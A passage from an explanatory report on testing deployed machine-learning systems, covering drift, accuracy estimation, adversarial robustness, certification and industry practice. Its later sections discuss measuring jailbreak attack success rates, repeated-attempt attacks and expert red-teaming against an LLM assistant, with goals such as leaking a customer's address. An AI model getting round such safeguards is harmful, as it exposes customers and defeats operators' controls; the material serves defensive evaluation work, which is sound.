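and compares it with a standard statistical limit. For three categories and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the limit is 5.99. With 100 messages at each time, the result is 3.1, so the change could be chance. With 1,000 at each time, it is 31, and the change is almost certainly real. But with 10,000 at each time, any index above 0.0012 would trigger an alarm. The test can show that a change is real, but someone still has to decide whether it is large enough to matter.

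The bank has thirty features to monitor. Testing each one monthly with a 5% risk of a false alarm would produce an average of 1.5 false alarms a month, so the bank needs a stricter threshold or a correction for multiple tests, which Ba also describes.

The choice of categories affects the result. If the firm combined messages containing several questions with pasted threads, its index would fall from 0.063 to 0.041. If a category is empty at either time, the index can't be calculated, and Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Pooling data from different sites can also hide drift. *REDNET-ML* (2026), which predicts harmful algae along the Omani coast, compared its risk scores for 2025 with those of earlier years. The index was between 1.4 and 5.2 at individual plants but about 0.79 when all the plants were pooled.

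A long monitoring window delays the alarm. Ten days after the customers' messages change, a 30-day window still contains 20 days of old messages, and the index is only 0.007. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) set its alarm threshold in advance and also used 30-day windows. It missed 27 of the 479 drifted windows counted from the day the drift began, but none of the 449 counted from 30 days later. A shorter window reacts faster but contains fewer cases, so chance affects its result more.

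### When drift and accuracy part ways

A low population stability index (PSI) does not show that a model still works. Suppose unemployment rises and borrowers in every income band become twice as likely to default. If the mix of applicants stays the same, the PSI for income is zero, yet the model now underestimates everyone's risk. The link between inputs and outcomes has changed, and no statistic that uses only the inputs can detect this.

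A high index may not reflect any harm to the model's performance. If the share of applicants who apply by phone rises from 20% to 60%, the PSI is 0.72, far above the threshold for action. But if the model gives the method of application almost no weight, its scores will barely change. Leest and colleagues note that drift measures correlate only weakly with actual drops in performance. The bank can use these measures to decide what to investigate, but it shouldn't retrain the model because of a high index alone.

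### Estimating accuracy without labels

Evaluators can estimate current accuracy by reweighting old results to match the current mix of inputs. In the assistant example, accuracy on the three kinds of message was 98%, 95% and 82%. With the new shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the average falls from 93.9% to 92.3%. This estimate assumes that accuracy within each kind of message has stayed the same and, more generally, that the link between inputs and outcomes has not changed.

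The assumption can fail because of a fault in the data. Leest and colleagues used a music-streaming service's data to predict which users would cancel. In one scenario users became less active, and in another a failed data join replaced half the users' activity figures with zeros. Recorded activity fell in both, but in the second many of the users who appeared inactive were as active as before.

The researchers compared reweighting with optimal transport. That method matches current records to old ones and assumes that only the recorded values have changed, not the outcomes. The table shows the average error in the estimated performance score, which runs from 0 to 1:

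| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Estimates based on the wrong assumption were worse than assuming that nothing had changed. When both changes happened together, neither method did better than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend recording faults in the data pipeline, reproducing them in old labelled data and then adjusting for changes in the population. This generally improved the estimates, but it works only for faults that the organisation has recorded.

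Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. If the credit model estimates a 4% chance of default and the bank predicts repayment, the confidence in that prediction is 96%. A model is calibrated if, for example, predictions made with 96% confidence are correct 96% of the time. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy. If the confidence in predictions for three applicants is 96%, 90% and 69%, the bank can calculate an estimated accuracy of 85% the same day.

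*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that calibration often fails under distribution shift, which is when the bank needs the accuracy estimate. Suppose the model gives every accepted applicant a 5% chance of default, and a recession raises the actual default rate to 10%. The model's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, but its average confidence stays at 95%.

A model can be overconfident even without a recession. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain that overconfidence is often worse when one outcome is rare, as default is. A single correction for all the bank's predictions would mostly fit the borrowers who repay, so their tool adjusts confidence separately for each class. *Suitability Filter* (2025) also relies on signals such as confidence, but tests whether performance has fallen instead of estimating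 its level. Neither approach can detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes if the model's inputs and outputs look the same as before.

The assistant returns only text, but the firm can ask it how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues asked models this after each task and found that recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Newer models were also generally better at giving correct results higher confidence than wrong ones on customer-service tasks, but not on general research tasks. The firm would still need some labelled answers to check whether its own assistant's stated confidence is related to how often it is correct.

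### The cost of labelling a sample

The most dependable estimate comes from checking a random sample of current cases. To estimate an accuracy p to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, the number of cases needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ E².

For an accuracy of 90% and a margin of 2 points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0004, or about 865 cases. Checking them at three minutes each takes about 43 hours. If the firm wants the same precision for each of three kinds of message, and accuracy is about 90% in each, it needs about 2,600 cases. For a kind of message with an accuracy of 80%, it needs 1,537.

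A difference between two months' figures is less precise than either figure alone. If each figure has a margin of error of 2 points, the difference has a margin of about 2.8. For the 500 reworded refund questions in the first example, an accuracy of 97% has a margin of 1.5 points, or more if many of them are versions of the same few questions. A result of exactly 97% therefore doesn't establish that the assistant meets its 97% threshold.

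### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The bank can't buy labels this way, because nobody can look at a new loan and tell whether the borrower will default. The bank refuses 60,000 applicants a year. If it accepts the same number, it will make 120,000 decisions before it has a full year's outcomes for the first loans.

An earlier signal is the share of borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months. The bank should compare new loans with older loans when they were the same age, since borrowers have had less time to miss payments on a three-month-old loan than on a two-year-old one. It should also check in past data that early missed payments were followed by defaults, because some borrowers may have missed a payment only because they forgot to set up a direct debit.

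A bank cannot observe whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. If its model wrongly treats people with short credit histories as bad risks, the bank refuses them and never gets the repayment data that would reveal the error. The model's accuracy on accepted applicants may still look excellent. A credit bureau may have records of how some refused applicants repaid other lenders, but only those whom another lender accepted, and they were probably better risks than the rest.

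A bank can directly test its model on applicants the model would refuse by lending to a random sample of them. If 20% of them default and each default costs £3,000, the bank would lose about £519,000 on a sample of 865, before counting interest from those who repay. It could reduce the loss by sampling only people just beyond the cut-off or by offering smaller loans, but the results would then apply only to those people or to loans of that size. If the bank doesn't run such an experiment, it should state that its accuracy figures cover only accepted applicants.

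### After a vendor update

The firm gets feedback much faster, but the vendor can change the model without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an incident reported by Anthropic in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, although the interface had not changed.

The cheapest way to notice a change in a model is to track log probabilities, the numbers from which the model picks its next piece of text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" to a model, requested one piece of text in reply and tested whether the average log probabilities had changed. The method detected changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

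The researchers monitored 189 hosted models hourly for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. However, only 23% of the models they could reach through one large marketplace returned log probabilities. The method also can't distinguish a harmless hardware change from a change that breaks the refund answers.

The firm therefore needs a fixed set of test conversations with known correct results. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set whenever the vendor, model version, instructions, search method or main documents change. The paper compares runs by breaches of the rules, such as a new factual error, and ignores harmless differences in wording.

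*RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, for example from answering to handing over to staff. This measure finds conversations that someone should read, but it can't detect a wrong answer that replaces a right one, so the firm also has to score correctness. Suppose 20 of 500 conversations go from right to wrong after an update and 15 go from wrong to right. The net loss of 5 could easily be due to chance, since chance alone typically produces a difference of about √35, or 6, among 35 changes. If 40 got worse and 15 got better, the net loss of 25 would be much larger than the typical difference of about √55, or 7.

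Some results vary between runs of the same model, so the firm should run the test set at least twice and record how many results differ. It should do this before an update, because the old version may not be available afterwards.

An overall score can also improve while an important part gets worse. For example, if correct refund answers fall from 97 to 90 out of 100 while other correct answers rise from 376 to 388 out of 400, the total still rises from 473 to 478. Chishti and colleagues propose setting a separate threshold for each kind of risk and requiring a review before the firm adopts an update that misses any threshold. They tried this on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts. Database and login code stayed stable, but newer models failed some tasks that required a strict output format. The trial shows that the procedure is workable, but with only three to five runs per prompt,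 it does not show how often updates cause harm.

Some of the example thresholds require 100% compliance. If each of 500 checks has a 0.1% chance of failing, at least one will fail in 39% of test rounds. The firm could repeat a failed check before blocking an update, as long as it sets the number of repeats in advance and stops after any serious failure, such as revealing another customer's address.

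Longer conversations are difficult to replay because the customer's scripted reply may make no sense if the assistant asks a different question from last time. Testers therefore often have another language model play the customer, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers behaved differently from real people on 165 airline and retail tasks. The firm should keep the simulated customer the same while it compares versions of the assistant, as it should with a model used as a judge.

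The answers recorded as correct need checking too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. An accurate test set still goes out of date as products and policies change. *RADE* therefore recommends testing each update on fresh cases as well as the fixed set. The firm could draw 100 recent conversations each month, have staff mark them, and add examples of any new kind of failure to the fixed set.

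## Measuring robustness to deliberate attack

The firm can grade recent conversations to learn how well its assistant handles ordinary customers, but this won't show how it would handle someone trying to get a refund they aren't owed. That person can try many wordings and needs only one to work. The bank has a similar problem with applicants who adjust their stated income until the model accepts them. Testers therefore search for the most damaging input within some limit, and the result depends heavily on how well they search.

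### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model handles correctly under every change up to a stated size, usually written ε. Testers cannot try every change to a photograph, so they run an attack, a program that searches for a change that makes the model err, and count the inputs for which the attack finds none.

Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly. If an attack finds changes that make the model misclassify 300 of those 950, the measured robust accuracy is 65%. If another attack then succeeds on 200 more, the figure drops to 45%, although the model is the same. Any figure from real attacks is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may exist.

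Robust accuracy also depends on ε and on how the tester measures the size of a change. For images, common measures are the number of altered pixels, the largest change to any pixel, and the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that an attack may do well at one value of ε and badly at others. A curve of robust accuracy against ε is more informative than a single point.

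### Faulty attack software

A weak attack makes a model look robust, and so does a good attack with a mistake in its code. *AttackBench* (2024) compared 102 implementations of attacks on nine image classifiers. Each attack could make up to 2,000 passes through the model per image. The benchmark recorded the smallest harmful change that each attack found for each image, and combined the best results from all the attacks into a reference curve. An attack's score on one model is

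optimality = (B − A) ÷ (B − A*),

where A is the area under the attack's robust accuracy curve, A* is the area under the reference curve, and B is the area if no attack ever succeeded. If B is 10, A* is 4 and A is 7, the attack scores 50%. The final score is the average over the models.

The same attack, called APGD, got very different scores depending on whose code the researchers ran:

| Images and measure of change | Better implementation | Worse implementation |
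|---|---|---|
| Small images (CIFAR-10), sum of all changes | Original code, 90.9% | ART library, 26% |
| Larger images (ImageNet), square root of summed squares | AdvLib library, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
| Larger images (ImageNet), largest change to any pixel | AdvLib library, 97% | Original code, 39.1% |

On the small images, the ART version started from five random points instead of one and used up its passes before trying smaller changes. On the larger images, the original code and AdvLib were written to maximise different measures of the model's error. A tester therefore can't avoid the problem by always using the original code. The error always makes the model look more robust than it is, but a gap of 60 points doesn't mean that robust accuracy at a particular ε would be 60 points too high, because these scores summarise whole curves.

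An easy way to catch some of these faults is to run the attack with no limit on how much it can change an image. It should then always succeed, because it could turn the image into a picture of something else. One attack in the Foolbox library succeeded on only 38% of the small images without a limit, so its failures under tighter limits are little evidence that the model is robust.

No attack scored 100%, so testers should combine several and count an input as robust only if all of them fail. The best attack isn't always worth the extra time. In one comparison on the larger images, APGD scored 98%, while PDPGD scored 97.3% in about a third of the time.

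### Attacks adapted to a defence

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) cites several papers from 2017 and 2018 in which stronger attacks broke defences that had looked effective. Some of these defences disrupted the gradient, which indicates how the output responds to a slight change in each input number. Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, so they missed harmful changes that attacks designed with the defence in mind could find.

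Evaluators now generally assume that the attacker knows the defence, and they search much harder for attacks that succeed. For example, one set of test problems for image models includes only images on which an attack of 100 steps from 1,000 starting points failed. If a vendor offers the firm a filter against hostile messages, the firm should ask whether the testers knew how the filter worked and had time to adapt their attacks to it. A test with a fixed list of old attacks is much weaker evidence that the filter is robust.

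### Formal verification

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers two alternatives to testing with attacks, formal verification and statistical methods. Formal verification aims to prove that no change within a limit alters the output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example that shows why this is hard. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each lie anywhere from −1 to 1. A network computes

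y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = y₁ + y₂.

Since z always equals 2x₁, it must lie between −2 and 2. The verification method that needs the least computation treats each step separately. It calculates that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, then adds those limits to get bounds of −4 and 4 for z. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove, for example, that z never exceeds 3, so the method would return "unknown".

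A complete method keeps going until it has an answer. It can split the range of each of the two inputs in half, which gives four pieces. The same arithmetic gives an upper limit of 3 or less on each piece, which completes the proof. But halving the ranges of thirty inputs would give about 1.07 billion pieces. Practical tools use tighter arithmetic and choose their splits carefully, but the worst case still grows exponentially. They also need a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 27 gigabytes to compute limits for a network with one very wide layer, until they divided the work between two processors.

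*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition between verification tools. The winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving that the property held or by finding an input that broke it. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108. A simple tool, meant to show what non-experts could achieve, solved 1,551.

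The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 138 million. But a network's size is a poor guide to how difficult a problem is. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that the problems for the largest network range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers had only about 70,000 parameters, after their developers removed layers and simplified the design. The sentence classifier had about 4,000 parameters and took 30 numbers as input.

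Outside the competition, *Veriphi* (2026) tested a 106-million-parameter model that plans aerospace logistics for Airbus. It proved the model robust to changes of up to 5% on four of ten sampled problems, in an average of 2.6 seconds per problem. Ten problems are too few to estimate how often such proofs succeed.

Proofs complement attacks because they set a lower limit on robust accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier that was right on 85.4% of unaltered images. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, a verification tool proved that the classifier was correct and robust to small changes on 60.3% of the test images, and ran out of time on another 14.3%. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 60.3% and 74.6%. The unresolved images alone took about 400 hours of computing.

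Verification tools can also be wrong. The tool that came fourth gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked the required example, while the winner gave one. Anyone can check a claimed failure by running the model on the input, but a claimed proof is harder to check. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that other software can verify.

### Exhaustive checks on decision trees

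If the bank's model consists of decision trees, the bank may not need these tools. The score changes only when a figure crosses a threshold in one of the trees, so the bank can get an exact result by testing one value in each interval between thresholds. Suppose applicants can misstate their income and monthly spending, and the trees have 100 thresholds for each within the range of plausible lies. The thresholds divide each range into 101 intervals, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations per applicant, or about 10 million runs for 1,000 refused applicants. A third figure with as many thresholds would raise the total to about a billion runs.

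The bank shouldn't aim only for the highest robustness score. A model that ignored income would be perfectly robust to lies about income, but it would be a worse model. If overstating income by 10% reverses many refusals, the bank may do better to check payslips than to change the model.

The firm can't check every message in this way. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible inputs to a language model grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text, there are 10⁵⁰ possible messages of ten pieces. A proof is feasible only for a restricted set of messages with a structure that software can exploit.

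### Statistical methods

Statistical methods estimate the probability of a failure instead of trying to rule it out. Under the draft third part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a tester sets a critical probability in advance, samples many changes, and counts the network as robust if the estimated probability of failure is below it. If n independent samples produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the probability is below about

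3 ÷ n.

Showing that fewer than one change in a million causes a failure takes about three million runs without a failure. The draft also describes methods that find rare failures with less computation by searching in stages, concentrating on changes that come progressively closer to causing a failure.

These estimates assume that changes arise at random from the distribution the tester chose. That is reasonable for sensor noise or typing errors, but attackers choose their changes deliberately. If one change in a billion reverses a decision, three million random samples will almost certainly miss it, while an attack that follows the gradient might find it in seconds. These methods can't give the guarantees that formal verification can, according to the draft. The draft's separate measure of resistance to attackers is the error rate when an attack may make changes up to a fixed maximum. This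 measure has the same weakness as any other test with real attacks.

### The certified radius

Random smoothing combines sampling with a proof. Instead of classifying an input once, the system adds random noise to many copies of it, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

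can alter the smoothed system's answer. R is the certified radius, and it limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

The formula works because noisy copies of two similar inputs overlap heavily. If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the probability of the original answer can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This bound equals one half when d is σΦ⁻¹(p), so at any shorter distance the original answer keeps its majority. The proof requires no assumptions about the model, so it works for networks too large to verify directly.

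Nobody knows p exactly, so the tester estimates it cautiously from many runs. Even if every run gives the same answer, the number of runs limits the radius. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the largest possible radius is 1.23 with 1,000 runs and 1.91 with 100,000. Cohen and colleagues (2019) used 100,000 runs per image, which took 15 seconds for a small image and 110 seconds for a larger one on a graphics processor of the time.

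Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the smoothed system classifies correctly with a radius of at least a given size. On the larger images, the paper's best results were:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by about 3% of their range. More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

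The guarantee applies only to the smoothed system, so an organisation has to use that system for its real decisions. Each decision needs far fewer runs than certification, but the system gave no answer for 12% of images with 100 runs per image, and for 1% with 10,000 runs. A bank that smoothed its credit model would also have to explain to applicants why it had based its decision on the most common result across randomly altered versions of their applications.

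Some researchers summarise a system by its average certified radius, counting wrong answers as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues against this. One problem is that R grows without limit as p approaches 1. If σ = 0.5, a system with p = 0.9 on every input has an average radius of 0.64, while a system with p = 0.9999 on half its inputs and wrong answers on the rest averages 0.93. The second system scores higher although half its answers are wrong. Certified accuracy at a few fixed radii would reveal this.

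### Whether the guarantee covers the real threat

A certified radius is useful only if attackers are limited to changes of that size. In a credit application, the distance may treat a change in stated income the same as an equal change in the credit bureau's record of debt, once both are on a common scale. But an applicant can easily misstate income by 50% and may be unable to change the bureau's record. For text, it is hard even to define a suitable distance. Adding "not" to a message changes little text but reverses its meaning, and a hostile customer can rewrite the whole message.

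Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security. They object that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification methods, and that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect too much. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification as a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses, and points out that a proof ends the cycle of new defences and new attacks. Both positions are reasonable. A model that fails under tiny changes has a real weakness, but one that passes may still fail under larger changes or other kinds of attack. A bank that reports a certified radius should therefore also state what an applicant could alter.

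### Attack success rate and the number of attempts

For assistants built on language models, the usual metric is the attack success rate. Testers can calculate it per attempt or per goal, such as getting the assistant to reveal another customer's address, and the two rates can differ enormously. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

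1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

| Success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Real attackers may do better than the table suggests, because they learn from their failures.

The average success rate per attempt isn't enough to predict how many goals testers will achieve over many attempts. If every goal has a 1% chance of success per attempt, testers will achieve about 63% of the goals after 100 attempts at each. If instead one goal in ten has a 10% chance and the rest are impossible, the average is still 1%, but testers will achieve only about 10% of the goals however long they continue. The firm should therefore record results for each goal separately.

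If 300 independent attempts at a goal all fail, the firm can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. But at a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 5%, the firm would need about 5,840 independent attempts, all of them failures. These limits apply only to the kind of attempt the testers made, because 300 slight variations on one trick are not independent evidence about other tricks.

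### Comparing attack success rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* examines when attack success rates from different tests can be compared. The most obvious problem is that tests may allow different numbers of attempts. In one published comparison on an older model, Llama 2, a new attack method had a success rate of 89% and an established one had 31%. But the testers generated 392 responses per goal with the new method and only one with the established method. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 responses would succeed 98% of the time.

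The researchers also sent harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any special technique. Their judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for its best specialised attack on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the specialised attack's apparent success seems to have come from repetition. Testers should include plain repetition as a baseline for any new method.

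The goals also have to be harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. The researchers considered only one of the set's ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. An assistant that answers such questions isn't necessarily unsafe.

The judge, usually another language model, can distort the comparison too. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

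α × (share of successes the judge detects) + (1 − α) × (share of failures it counts as successes).

In the paper's example, two systems have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. But it makes different kinds of mistake on each, so one system's success rate appears to be 60% and the other's 46%.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose the judge detects 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. It would then report a true success rate of 1% as 2.9%. Over 100 attempts per goal, it would report at least one success for 87% of the goals even if every attempt had failed. The firm can avoid this by having staff confirm each reported success. With 20 goals and 300 attempts at each, a 2% false alarm rate would produce about 120 responses to read, which might take two hours. Staff also need to check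 a sample of the responses the judge marked harmless to find successes it missed.

Vendors often report attack success rates in a model's system card, a document about how they tested it. The firm can compare the rates in two cards only if the tests used similar attack goals, numbers of attempts, attackers and judges. Even then, the vendor tested the model without the firm's instructions, help pages and customer records. A low success rate for requests about weapons is also poor evidence that the assistant will refuse to issue unauthorised refunds. The firm can use the cards to narrow its choice of vendors, but then has to test the complete assistant against its own list of attack goals.

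### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, people with relevant skills try to make a system fail, and change their approach as they learn how it responds. They can find failures that nobody had thought to include in an automated test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that such work often serves as an "existence proof" and needn't produce a rate. For example, if a tester gets the assistant to reveal another customer's address even once, the firm has a problem to fix.

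A fraud investigator could test the bank's system by trying to get an invented applicant with poor finances accepted. The investigator might find a gap between the bank's data sources that lets an applicant conceal a debt. An attack program that only alters numbers on the application form would miss this gap.

Red-teaming is expensive because it depends on skilled people. Three people working for five days at £800 a day each cost £12,000, not including the cost of fixing what they find. The result also depends on who is on the team, what access they have and when they stop, so another team may find different faults. If a second team finds nothing after an update, the assistant may have improved or the team may have been less skilled.

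The firm can roughly gauge repeatability by having two teams work separately on the same version. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with four in common. The second team found a third of the first team's faults. If it also found a third of all faults, there are about 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30 in total. The teams found 18 different faults between them, so about 12 remain. This is probably an underestimate, because both teams tend to find the easy faults, and with only four in common the estimate is very imprecise. It still gives the firm a reason not to treat the list as complete.

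To make later tests more comparable, the firm should record the hours worked, the access each team had and every attempt, including failed ones. It can then turn each fault into a repeatable test with several variations. Otherwise, it may block only the exact wording a tester used and leave the underlying weakness in place.

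## What organisations do in practice and what limits them

Few organisations seem to test their systems as thoroughly as the bank and the firm could. Most of the evidence comes from interviews in which people describe how they produce explanations, how they test products built on language models, and why they do less than the guidance recommends. The guidance is part of the problem because it covers how to report a test in far more detail than how to run one.

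### What the recommendations cover

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers and official documents from 2020 to 2025 on how to evaluate AI systems. They extracted 730 recommendations and related points, and labelled each with the stage or stages of evaluation it concerned.

| Stage of evaluation | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency | 44% |
| Test design | 26% |
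| Scope and objectives | 24% |
| Metrics and scoring | 22% |
| Reliability and validity | 21% |
| Human evaluation | 9% |
| Robustness and stress tests | 6% |
| Monitoring after release | 5% |
| Logging, tools and test infrastructure | 2% |

These shares measure how often authors raise a topic, but one thorough guide to stress testing could be more useful than fifty brief mentions. The reviewers also excluded 24 papers as too narrow, and some of these may have covered robustness in depth. Still, the imbalance is large, and Reuel and colleagues infer that authors in this field see the weaknesses of AI evaluation mainly as failures of disclosure. An organisation could follow much of this advice by reporting more about the tests it already runs.

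Test results are also poorly reported. The same paper examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure, at least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as how much randomness the tester allowed in the model's answers. Most of these results concern models rather than deployed systems, so they matter mainly to a firm choosing a vendor, which will rarely be able to reproduce the scores it is comparing.

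### Who receives explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, an early account of explanations in use. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation methods. The other 30 or so described what their organisations had done. In most cases, the engineers who built the model used the explanations to find faults.

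The paper lists eight examples. The explanations went to engineers in five of them, and to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in one each. None went to the people the decisions affected.

The interviewees gave several reasons for this. Explanations often contradicted what subject experts believed, partly because models had picked up meaningless patterns in the data. Such explanations help engineers find faults but are awkward to show to customers. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, and others risked exposing private training data. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to find. More basically, organisations lacked a way to decide what they wanted explanations for.

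All eight organisations judged their explanations with a computed metric. For the explanations given to loan officers, the metric was completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. Shapley values meet this requirement by definition, so passing the test is almost no evidence that a loan officer understood the explanation.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. In studies from before 2022, teams mostly improvised their explanations, but since 2023 more of them have followed a routine. For example, German practitioners interviewed by Habiba and colleagues described formal requirements from regulation, clients and their own risk managers. Teams also adapt the output of SHAP and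 LIME to highlight what a particular audience needs. In health care and finance, employers now more often assign staff to design explanations with subject experts.

The audience has therefore widened to include more professionals outside the engineering team. There is much less evidence that explanations reach the people the systems affect, or that anyone tests them on those people. Deng and colleagues found that companies usually involve users indirectly, through staff such as user-experience researchers, and only after settling the main features. The review has no count of who receives explanations, so engineers may still be the main audience.

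These studies examined robustness far less often than fairness testing, explainability and documentation, the three tasks they covered most. That may reflect the researchers' interests more than the companies'. In two of the four surveys that compared priorities, practitioners ranked reliability and safety above transparency. Much robustness work probably happens in quality assurance and security teams, which researchers studying "responsible AI" may not think to interview.

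### How teams test products built on language models

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people whose position is close to the firm's. Most of them build products on language models that belong to someone else. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 consulted experts and 13 ran automated tests. Only three used a language model as a judge. Nobody ran a full suite of public benchmarks on their product, and one person called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for the purpose.

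Twelve of the 19 participants began with what they called vibe checks, trying the system to see whether the answers felt right. These checks can be done carefully. The designer of a creative-writing assistant, for example, kept a large spreadsheet of prompts and recorded whether each result sounded like the intended character. Another participant used informal prompting to decide what to look for, then generated answers with different models and settings for users to rate.

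van der Maden and colleagues argue that open-ended outputs make this kind of judgment necessary, and that researchers should help teams make it more systematic instead of trying to replace it. The argument is convincing for tone or humour. It is weaker for refunds, where staff can mark an answer right or wrong.

The interviews don't show how common any of this is. The nearest thing to a count is a study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, which van der Maden and colleagues summarise. It drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Manual testing took up 76.6% of the teams' testing effort, only 36.3% of teams had proper mechanisms for evaluation, and 46.5% chose their metrics ad hoc. Microsoft has more money and expertise than most companies that use language models, so figures elsewhere may well be worse.

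### Gaps in nine systems

A more detailed picture of what is missing comes from Amadeus, a travel-technology company. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, defined 20 types of technical shortfall under the EU's AI Act and looked for them in questionnaires about nine AI systems. These are the types that bear most directly on accuracy and robustness:

| Gap | Systems with the gap, out of 9 |
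|---|---|
| Accuracy metrics missing or unsuitable | 2 |
| Metrics in use, but no acceptance threshold | 3 |
| Tests only under offline or laboratory conditions | 3 |
| No monitoring of live performance | 3 |
| No definition of what robustness means for the system | 1 |
| No testing with attacks | 1 |
| No monitoring for drift | 2 |

Eight of the nine systems had at least one of the first four gaps. The true numbers could be higher, because the data contain only three or four answers for each of eight systems, and someone may not have asked about a particular gap. The data also include no examples of gaps in interpretability, and nine systems are too few to estimate how common any gap is.

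The distinctions are still useful because two organisations can give the same answer to a compliance question and need different remedies. Even an organisation that answers "yes" can have a gap. One said that it tracked a measure of ranking quality but computed it only offline. Driouich and colleagues also rate the effort that remedies take. Changing a document or a setting is low effort, a new set of tests is medium, and new infrastructure or retraining is high.

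### A fraud model at audit

Explanations can also deteriorate unnoticed. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes a fraud-detection model at an unnamed financial company that processed 50,000 transactions a day. Pathak scored explanations on how much of the prediction the largest SHAP attributions covered, how well SHAP and LIME agreed, and how stable the explanations of similar decisions were from week to week. Over a year, accuracy stayed at about 98.5%, but the share of sampled decisions whose explanations fell below the required score rose from 11% to 23%. Auditors then asked why the system had refused a particular transaction, and the team could not give an explanation that met the standard.

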